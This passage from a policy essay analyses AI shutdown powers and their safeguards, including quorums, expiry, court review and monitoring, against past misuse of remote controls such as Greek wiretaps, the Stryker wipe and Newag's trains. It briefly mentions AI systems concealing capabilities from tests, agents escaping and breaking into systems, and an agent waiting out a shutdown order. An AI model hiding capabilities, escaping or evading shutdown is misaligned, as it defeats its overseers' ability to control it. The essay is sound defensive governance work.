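MedTech Dive reports that the attack disrupted Stryker's ordering, shipping and manufacturing for weeks, although the company's sales for the quarter still grew by 2.6% to $6 billion. Britain's National Health Service had to use a temporary ordering system, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The same publication describes Handala as backed by Iran, and the attack came less than two weeks after the United States and Israel began striking Iran.

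CISA's main advice was to give each administrator as little power as the job requires, strengthen logins, and require a second administrator to approve drastic actions such as wiping devices. It recommended the same approval for changes to administrators' own powers. Otherwise, an attacker who can create new administrators could create the second approver too.

### Polish trains that stopped in rivals' workshops

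In Poland, Newag is accused of disabling the Impuls passenger trains it manufactures. Railways that buy the trains can hire other companies to service them, and one of these companies, SPS, found that trains would not start again after it had worked on them. RailTarget reports that when SPS tried to tow a stuck train with a working one, the working train stopped too. With more than half of the trains out of service, the Lower Silesian Railway had to change its timetable and find replacements, and SPS faced penalties of several thousand złoty a day.

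Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains. The 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one, so SPS hired the Polish hacking group Dragon Sector. The group got the trains running and said it had found deliberate locks in the software. Railway News' *Hacked Polish Trains* (2025) summarises allegations that the code disabled trains after repairs Newag had not authorised. The Polish press made the story public in late 2023.

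Newag denies interfering with the trains. It called the allegations slander and part of an illegal publicity campaign by competitors, according to The Tech Tribune's *Polish Hackers Fix Sabotaged Trains, Face Lawsuits from Railway Giant Newag*. It has also sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). The copyright case opened on 28 August 2024, with Newag asking for almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million). Woźniak's *Newag admits* reports that the company accepted in that case that the hackers had not modified the trains' software. The dispute was still going on in March 2025, and there is no sign of a final ruling since.

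The circumstances look bad for Newag. The trains often failed after other companies had serviced them, and Newag's own explanation implies that a system on board had stopped them. An innocent explanation is still possible, such as a badly documented safety feature that reacted to unfamiliar repairs, and a court has yet to decide.

If the hackers are right, the lock was already in the software, so nobody broke in or sent a command, and stronger passwords would not have protected the railway. The railway needed someone to reverse-engineer the software. The people who did that now have to defend themselves in court, which may discourage others who suspect a hidden lock from looking for it.

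### Governments that switch off the internet

Internet providers need to be able to disconnect parts of their networks, for example to isolate a fault. A government that licenses the providers can order them to disconnect a city or a whole country.

The digital rights group Access Now and a coalition of other organisations counted 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023 (*KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*). Myanmar had at least 95 of the shutdowns, according to CADE's *Global internet shutdowns reach record high in 2025, report finds*, and The Wire reports that 75 were still in force when 2026 began. The count includes long-term blocks on messaging and other platforms as well as complete blackouts.

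Russia's internet shutdowns show how hard it can be to tell protection from repression. Access Now (2026) links widespread disruptions in 2025 to "alleged drone threats" and to major political events. Some drones use mobile networks to navigate or send back video, so cutting mobile data can help protect a city. It also makes it harder for people there to organise a protest or send out pictures of one, and they can't tell from losing their connection which effect the government intended.

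Elsewhere the political motive is often clearer. UNESCO has warned that governments increasingly cut internet access during protests, elections and crises (UN Geneva, 2026).

Users notice an internet shutdown at once, but this visibility has not stopped the practice. In 2016, the UN Human Rights Council condemned deliberate disruptions that violate human rights law (Internet Society, 2026). That year, 28 countries had at least one shutdown, little more than half the number in 2025. Some of the increase may come from better monitoring. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that the coalition grew from about 70 organisations to more than 366 over the same period.

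### How often does misuse happen?

These cases became known because something went wrong. A wiretapping system that only the police used, always with a warrant, would not make the news. The cases therefore prove that people misuse such systems, but not how often. Estimating that would require counting all the phone companies with interception functions and all the businesses that can wipe their devices remotely, then finding out how many had those systems misused.

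Some misuse also stays hidden, so the known cases of secret surveillance are a minimum. The intruders in Greece might have listened for years longer if they had tested their update properly. The record of destructive attacks is probably more complete, because a company notices when tens of thousands of its devices stop working. Hidden locks fall between the two, since everyone can see that the train has stopped but few people can find out why.

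Internet shutdowns come closest to giving a rate of misuse, which makes them better evidence about a shutdown power held by states than any single scandal. In a single year, 52 countries had deliberate internet shutdowns, about 27% of the United Nations' 193 member states. Most governments did not do this, though many presumably could have. Not every shutdown was necessarily an abuse, and a brief local one counts as much as a long national one.

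### Phone locks, a switch with little reported abuse

Apple introduced Activation Lock, a theft lock for iPhones, in 2013. Only the owner's account password can release it, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's Activation Lock drives iPhone thefts down 40% in San Francisco*. Google and Samsung later added similar features.

Phone thefts then fell sharply in several cities. In San Francisco, thefts and robberies of iPhones dropped by 40% from 2013 to 2014, according to CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction*. In New York, iPhone thefts fell by 25%. The Jordan Times' *Smartphone kill switches credited with stifling theft* reported that the monthly number of stolen phones in London halved after September 2013, which meant 20,000 fewer victims a year.

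The lock probably did not cause all of the drop in iPhone thefts, because thefts and robberies of every kind fell by 22% in San Francisco over the same period. If iPhone thefts had fallen at the same rate, there would have been 78 for every 100 the year before. There were 60, which is 23% fewer.

Some thieves also switched to other phones. Smartphone thefts overall fell by 27% in San Francisco. If half the stolen phones were iPhones, thefts of other models fell by only 14%, less than crime in general. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reported that thefts of Samsung phones increased after Apple introduced its lock. New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, inferred that criminals were choosing phones without a lock. He had promoted the locks and wanted them to look successful, but his explanation fits the figures.

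These figures don't measure abuse. A thief or violent partner who learned an owner's password could lock the owner out, and the police might record this as something else or never hear about it. But there is no known case of someone using the phone lock to disable tens of thousands of devices at once, as hackers did with the wipe command at Stryker.

### What was different about the phone lock

The table compares who held each switch and how far it reached.

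| System | Who was meant to use it | Who misused it, or allegedly did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek phone taps | Phone company staff, for police with a warrant | Unknown intruders | About 100 chosen phones |
| US wiretap systems | Phone company staff, for police with legal authority | Salt Typhoon | Information on an unknown number of police targets |
| Stryker's device management | The company's own administrators | Handala | Nearly 80,000 devices in three hours |
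| Newag trains | Unclear; Newag spoke of a safety system | Newag, which denies it | One train at a time |
| Internet connections | Internet providers | Governments | Up to a whole country |
| Phone locks | The phone's owner | Few reported cases | The owner's own devices |

Stryker's system is the most useful comparison for the phone lock, because both can disable a lost device remotely. An attacker with one powerful Stryker account could reportedly reach every device in the company, whereas a thief who steals a phone owner's password can reach only that owner's devices. The thief would have to steal tens of thousands of passwords to do the same damage.

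Reach doesn't fully explain the harm these systems can do, though. The Greek intruders tapped only about 100 phones, but they may have learned state secrets because they could choose which phones to tap. If the allegations against Newag are true, it needed to stop only a few trains at a time to hurt a competitor.

The risk of misuse also depends on what the holder of the control stands to gain. People who lock their own phones for no reason harm only themselves. A manufacturer that locks out a rival's repairs may win the next service contract, and a government that cuts off a protest may stay in power, while most of the harm falls on others.

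A locked phone has to check with Apple before anyone can set it up again, so Apple could presumably refuse to reactivate a great many phones. Apple has a strong commercial reason not to, because customers would stop buying its phones. An AI supplier has a similar incentive to keep its models running, but a government can override that incentive, as the order of June 2026 showed.

An AI shutdown capability cannot simply copy the phone lock, because someone other than the owner may have to use it if the owner refuses to act or has lost control of the system. Designers can still limit how many systems one command or stolen password can stop, but this would also slow the shutdown of an AI that has spread to thousands of machines.

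## The safeguards compared

Whoever can shut down an AI system usually doesn't own it and loses little if the shutdown is wrong, so other safeguards have to restrain them. In the table below, "the Act" is the American AI Kill Switch Act, and "the June order" is the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic.

| Safeguard | Whom it restrains | Whom it leaves free | Cost in an emergency | Where it exists or is missing |
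|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | An official with no evidence | A thief; an official with another law to use | Nobody may have listed the danger | In the Act; missing from the June order |
| Least disruptive effective measure | An official who wants a broad shutdown | Anyone who wants to hurt one customer | Time lost on measures that fail | Partly in the Act; missing from the British amendment |
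| Quorum | A lone thief or insider | A government that controls the holders | Delay, or too few holders within reach | In MIRI's draft treaty; missing from the Act |
| Automatic expiry | A government that drags out an order | Anyone who needs only a few days | Renewals during a crisis | In MIRI's 30-day emergency limits; missing from the Act and the June order |
| Prompt court review | A government without legal grounds | A thief; a government that wins in days | Little, if the order stands meanwhile | The Act allows review but sets the court no deadline |
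| Public record of use | An official who acts in secret | A government that doesn't mind being seen | Early publication may warn the target | Missing from the Act and the US voluntary framework |
| Limits on data | A spy, a thief or a later government | A holder content to stop everything | Blunter shutdowns | In Petrie's firmware licence; missing from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence |
| Monitoring kept apart from shutdown | A hacker or official who controls one body | A government that controls both | Time to pass on evidence | In Fleet Intelligence so far; missing from the Act |
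| Compensation | A government that must defend its budget | A thief; a government that can afford it | Officials may hesitate | For operators only in the British amendment; missing from the Act |
| Open inspection of designs | A manufacturer with a hidden lock | A holder who acts openly | No delay, but attackers can study the design too | Partly promised for Fleet Intelligence; missing from Newag's trains |

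Only quorums, data limits, separate monitoring and open inspection do much against a thief, because the rest are legal rules.

### Triggers and the size of the response

How well a trigger works as a safeguard depends on the evidence an official must produce. On the Act's concealment trigger, FindLaw asks how anyone will know that AI systems are hiding their capabilities if the systems get really good at it. An official could treat a clean test as proof of concealment, and a company could hardly disprove that.

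A law could require the official to cite a test that a second laboratory can repeat, and to say whether other models on the market can do the same. The second requirement would have made the June order harder to justify, because GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5. The comparison might take a few hours, which is too long if an agent is already attacking hospitals. In that case the official could act at once and supply the comparison the next day.

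Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to ask for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident, so a gentle measure that fails doesn't qualify. Trying one measure after another gives an escaped agent time to move, so it may be safer to shut down more than necessary at first and restore the harmless services within hours.

Targeting a shutdown precisely limits the harm, but it also makes other people less likely to notice and object. The June order hurt so many people that politicians on two continents objected. If a government cut off one law firm, nobody else would lose anything, and few people would hear about it. A capability that can stop a single customer therefore needs to come with notice to that customer and a right to appeal. These protections matter less when everyone can see the shutdown.

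### How a quorum works

Software can enforce a quorum, the minimum number of keyholders who must agree to a shutdown. Each keyholder signs the order with a secret key, and the data centre rejects any order with too few valid signatures, so a thief who steals one key can't order a shutdown with it alone.

Suppose five people hold keys. Each has a 10% chance of being corrupted, which here means that someone could use a bribe, a threat or a stolen key to get their signature on a wrongful order. Separately, each has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. These figures are invented to show how the rule works.

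If any one holder can act alone, the system is safe from misuse only when all five are honest. The chance that at least one is corrupted is

1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41, or 41%.

If three must agree, misuse requires at least three corrupted holders. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five and five ways to choose four, so the chance is

(10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2) + (5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9) + 0.1^5 = 0.0086, or about 0.9%.

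A justified shutdown fails under the same rule if at least three holders are unreachable, which also has a chance of about 0.9%.

| Holders who must agree | Chance that wrongful shutdown is possible | Chance that a justified shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Whether three of five is the right threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. If an emergency were certain to happen, requiring two holders instead of three would reduce expected harm only if missing the emergency were more than nine times as harmful as a wrongful shutdown. If the emergency had a one-in-ten chance of happening, missing it would have to be more than 90 times as harmful. Someone who expects a rogue AI to kill everyone will think missing the emergency is that harmful and want fewer signatures,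 while someone who mainly fears misuse by a vindictive minister will want more.

The table understates the risk of failure because it is based on the assumption that every holder who answers the phone will agree. In July, Hugging Face knew that an agent had broken in but not whose it was. Five honest people looking at that evidence could easily have disagreed about what to shut down.

### When the holders answer to one government

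The calculations multiply the holders' chances together, which is valid only if their risks are independent. Suppose instead that all five are officials whom one president can dismiss, and that they are corrupted either all together or not at all. If there is a 10% chance that the president demands a wrongful shutdown and they obey, the chance of misuse is 10% under every rule in the table. Even requiring all five signatures leaves it at 10%, instead of the calculated one in 100,000.

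Even a weaker link between the holders' risks greatly increases the chance of misuse. If the chance of such a demand is 5%, and each holder otherwise faces an independent 10% risk, the chance of misuse under the three-holder rule is 5.8%, nearly seven times the original figure.

A single problem can also delay all the holders at once. In February 2020, people who help guard the master key of the internet's address system gathered in California for a scheduled signing, which needs at least three of seven key holders. They had to wait several days because a safe would not open.

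The Clipper chip had this weak kind of quorum, since the two agencies that each held half of every key were both in the executive branch. The Act lacks even that, because the Secretary only has to consult two other officials, and the president can dismiss all three.

A stronger American quorum would include people the president doesn't control, such as a judge, as well as technical experts with fixed terms whom the president could remove only for misconduct. Members of Congress from both parties would add independence, though courts might object to legislators carrying out an executive task.

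### Quorums of governments

Requiring several governments to agree is the most direct protection against one government's misuse. With two governments and the same 10% risks, requiring both to agree gives a 1% chance of misuse and a 19% chance of failure. MIRI's draft treaty follows this rule for decisions of its Executive Council. Plan A would let either the United States or China halt the chips in registered data centres, which gives a 19% chance of misuse and a 1% chance of failure. If any two of three governments can act, both chances are 2.8%.

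But a government is most likely to be unreachable, or to refuse, when the dangerous system belongs to its own armed forces or its most valuable company. One remedy is to exclude the accused country from the vote but protect it by limiting the order to sites that all members listed in advance. The rule should also prevent a group of allies from filling the quorum alone, for instance by requiring approval from three of five governments, including at least one from outside any alliance.

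An AI pause would start sooner if it didn't have to wait for a vote to approve it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. A short AI pause could begin in the same way, on one government's evidence, and end after a day unless a quorum confirmed it. A hostile government could abuse this to interrupt a rival's work repeatedly, so there would need to be a limit on how often each government could call a pause.

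ControlAI's plan for world leaders to alert one another would help governments act together, but each would still be deciding for itself.

A quorum can also make misuse easier, depending on which decision needs the signatures. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists "multiparty control" as a way to prevent risky training runs. If every party must approve a run before it starts, any one of them can block it. Similarly, if all five holders must sign each chip licence renewal, one corrupted holder can shut down every chip by refusing, and the chance of misuse is 41%.

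Requiring three signatures out of five for a renewal is much better, because it takes three refusals to stop the chips. But a holder who is asleep or cut off has the same effect as one who refuses. If each holder has a 19% chance of failing to sign, through being either corrupted or unreachable, the chance that at least three fail is 5.1%. Spare licences would protect owners against a short absence.

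### Should many people each hold a switch?

Some writers on AI safety want to give developers, executives, board members and several political leaders switches that would let each of them independently shut down an AI company's systems. Any of them could threaten to stop the company's research and services until it met safety conditions. Having more holders would make it more likely that someone took a credible warning seriously, and companies that knew this would take fewer risks. The same writers suggest that the United States and China could each hold a switch over the other's laboratories as mutual deterrence.

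The argument addresses a real weakness of quorums. Warnings often start with one worried engineer, who may never persuade the required three out of five executives if they are complacent.

But this is the rule that carried a 41% risk in the example, and the risk rises with the number of holders. If each holder has the same 10% chance of being corrupted, the chance that at least one is corrupted is 65% with ten holders and 88% with twenty. Each new holder also gives hackers another password to steal.

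Leverage over AI companies is a side benefit of holding a shutdown switch, because the holder can use it without an emergency. A threat to shut down a company's models works just as well when the demand has nothing to do with safety. A minister could demand that a chatbot stop criticising the government, and a board member could demand a contract for a friend. People who benefit from a switch in this way will want to keep it after the danger has passed, and others will want one too. Companies would end up obeying whichever holder demanded the most.

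Threats are also hard to police. If the company gives in, its models stay online and there is no shutdown order for a court to review or a public register to record. The comparison with nuclear deterrence understates the problem, because a government might well threaten to stop a laboratory for a week over tariffs, while a threat of nuclear war over them wouldn't be credible.

Letting many people start a brief pause but requiring a quorum to prolong it can keep much of the benefit. In the five-holder example, a wrongful one-hour pause would be possible 41% of the time, but a longer one only 0.9% of the time. OpenAI's escape began in testing, and an hour's delay in training or internal testing does little harm, so the pause should cover both. It should leave out models that hospitals are using.

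### Who should decide

Klaassen and Frazier ask in the title of their October 2026 essay who, "if anyone", should have a licence to kill AI. They complain that it is unclear who would trigger a kill switch, and they connect the demand for one with public fear. After the summer's incidents, six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. This helps explain why politicians want somebody to be able to stop AI, but it doesn't show whom the public would trust to do it.

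Colgan and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint, that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Both complaints apply to the United States. The Act names the Secretary of Homeland Security, but the Commerce Secretary issued the June order and could issue another. A state governor might also claim emergency powers. When several officials can each order a shutdown under a different law, any one of them can act without the others, however careful each law is. Adding a quorum to the Act would therefore achieve little unless Congress also closed the other legal routes.

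Who decides should also depend on the size of the action. A developer's own staff can see what their model is doing and can stop a session or an agent within minutes, so making them wait for an official would be dangerous. But they have commercial reasons to hesitate over a complete shutdown, so an official needs the power to overrule them for a short time. A decision to keep a model offline for weeks allows enough time to gather a quorum and hear from a judge.

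Alex Goryachev points out that a company running agents on a supplier's model can shut down its own integration but not the model, so it should settle the supplier's shutdown duties before signing a contract. TechTarget also advises technology managers to consider these duties in supplier contracts without waiting for a law.

### Limits that apply after an order

If a US federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without notice to the other side, it expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side consents to an extension. Under the same rule, the June order would have expired on 26 June unless Lutnick had justified it again. However, a real danger may outlast the order, or an AI agent may read the expiry date and wait. Renewal should therefore be quick for an official who has evidence, and the developer should have to confirm that it has fixed the fault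 before restarting the model.

Chip licences have the opposite default, because the chips shut down when a licence expires. Whoever controls renewal can do harm by doing nothing, and a court would have to order someone to act to prevent it.

A judge could review an order within, say, three days while the model stayed offline. This would barely reduce safety, and it would shrink the advantage a government gets from slow courts. The judge would need independent technical advice, since much of the evidence might be secret and most of the experts would work for the two sides. Customers should also be able to challenge an order, because Anthropic chose to negotiate while one of its customers sued.

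A public record of shutdown orders would let outsiders compare how officials treat different companies. It should include informal requests, because otherwise officials will avoid the record by phoning companies instead of issuing orders. Officials can disclose an order immediately, since users will notice that the model is gone, and withhold details of any security flaw until it is fixed. Publicity alone is a weak restraint, as the rising number of internet shutdowns shows, but that rise could be measured only because the shutdowns were recorded.

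Some people who worry that companies will be too slow to stop their own models suggest giving a regulator the shutdown switch and letting companies sue for damages if it is used needlessly. The risk of paying damages might make a careful regulator hesitate in a real emergency, but it would do little to deter a vindictive one, who would be spending public money. It would be better to pay damages from a central fund, so that officials don't have to protect their department's budget, and to discipline officials who act in bad faith. The fund should also compensate hospitals and other customers, who may lose more than the developer.

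### What the holder can see, and what others can check

Limits on data can make a shutdown cruder, as they did in June, when Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign.

A company can delete old readings of what its customers computed and still keep a permanent log of who used the shutdown controls. That log should be on a separate system that the holders of those controls can't edit. In Greece, Vodafone's five-day limit on keeping transaction logs did little for anyone's privacy and helped the intruders escape.

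If separate bodies handle monitoring and shutdown, the monitoring body can't shut AI systems down, and the shutdown body sees only the evidence for a particular case. A hacker or corrupt official in one body would then gain only one of the two powers. The Act would give both powers to one department, since its Secretary could order a shutdown and then inspect the company's records. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitors chips and apparently can't turn them off, but the separation would end if Nvidia added that function in an update.

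Open inspection would help customers discover such a change, and it exposes mistakes before anyone depends on the design. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* draws the comparison in its title. One of those mistakes was the US government's decision to classify Clipper's encryption method, which made it harder for outsiders to find flaws early.

Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend a published security design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, for the processor that enforces the rules on a chip. Publishing the design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Ansari argues that no chip can resist a determined government forever, so the realistic standard is hardware that shows signs of tampering, with inspectors to look for them.

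### What became of the 2024 guardrails

Sastry and colleagues proposed some of these safeguards in February 2024, in the same paper that discussed renewable chip certificates. Its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere, and they disagreed about which controls on computing power would be desirable. They warned that careless controls could threaten privacy, leak commercial and strategic secrets, and concentrate power. To limit those risks they suggested five guardrails:

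1. leave small-scale AI computing and computing unrelated to AI alone;
2. develop and use methods that protect privacy;
3. use controls on computing only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs;
4. review the list of controlled technologies periodically;
5. give every control substantive and procedural safeguards.

Lawmakers have mostly set thresholds that only very large AI projects would reach. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that a model does so only if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The proposed American Act would apply starting at $100 million of computing. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would come much closer to affecting ordinary users.

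Progress on privacy has been slower. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers to report their own computing, with no independent technical way to check their figures. This spares developers from intrusive monitoring, but it means the privacy-protecting checks Sastry and colleagues wanted are still mainly a research subject, and Fleet Intelligence went ahead without them.

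The two American approaches are at opposite extremes on whether to act before harm occurs. The June order took two models offline over a disputed risk, while the Act would make the Secretary wait for an incident before acting.

The EU can revise its threshold but has no automatic formula for doing so, while the American Act would require a yearly review. The computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that continues, a frontier model that just meets the threshold will, two years later, have used a sixteenth as much computing as the newest models, and EU law will still cover it unless the EU raises the threshold.

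The fifth guardrail has made the least progress in the United States. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* describes SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, as the most direct attempt to legislate for kill switches. It also quotes an expert who calls the present arrangements an honour system.

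Europe has gone further. According to Goryachev, the European Commission's AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market. A withdrawal would not cut off users outside the EU. The power comes from a law that developers could read two years in advance. A company can challenge the Commission's decisions in EU courts, but a decision normally stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.
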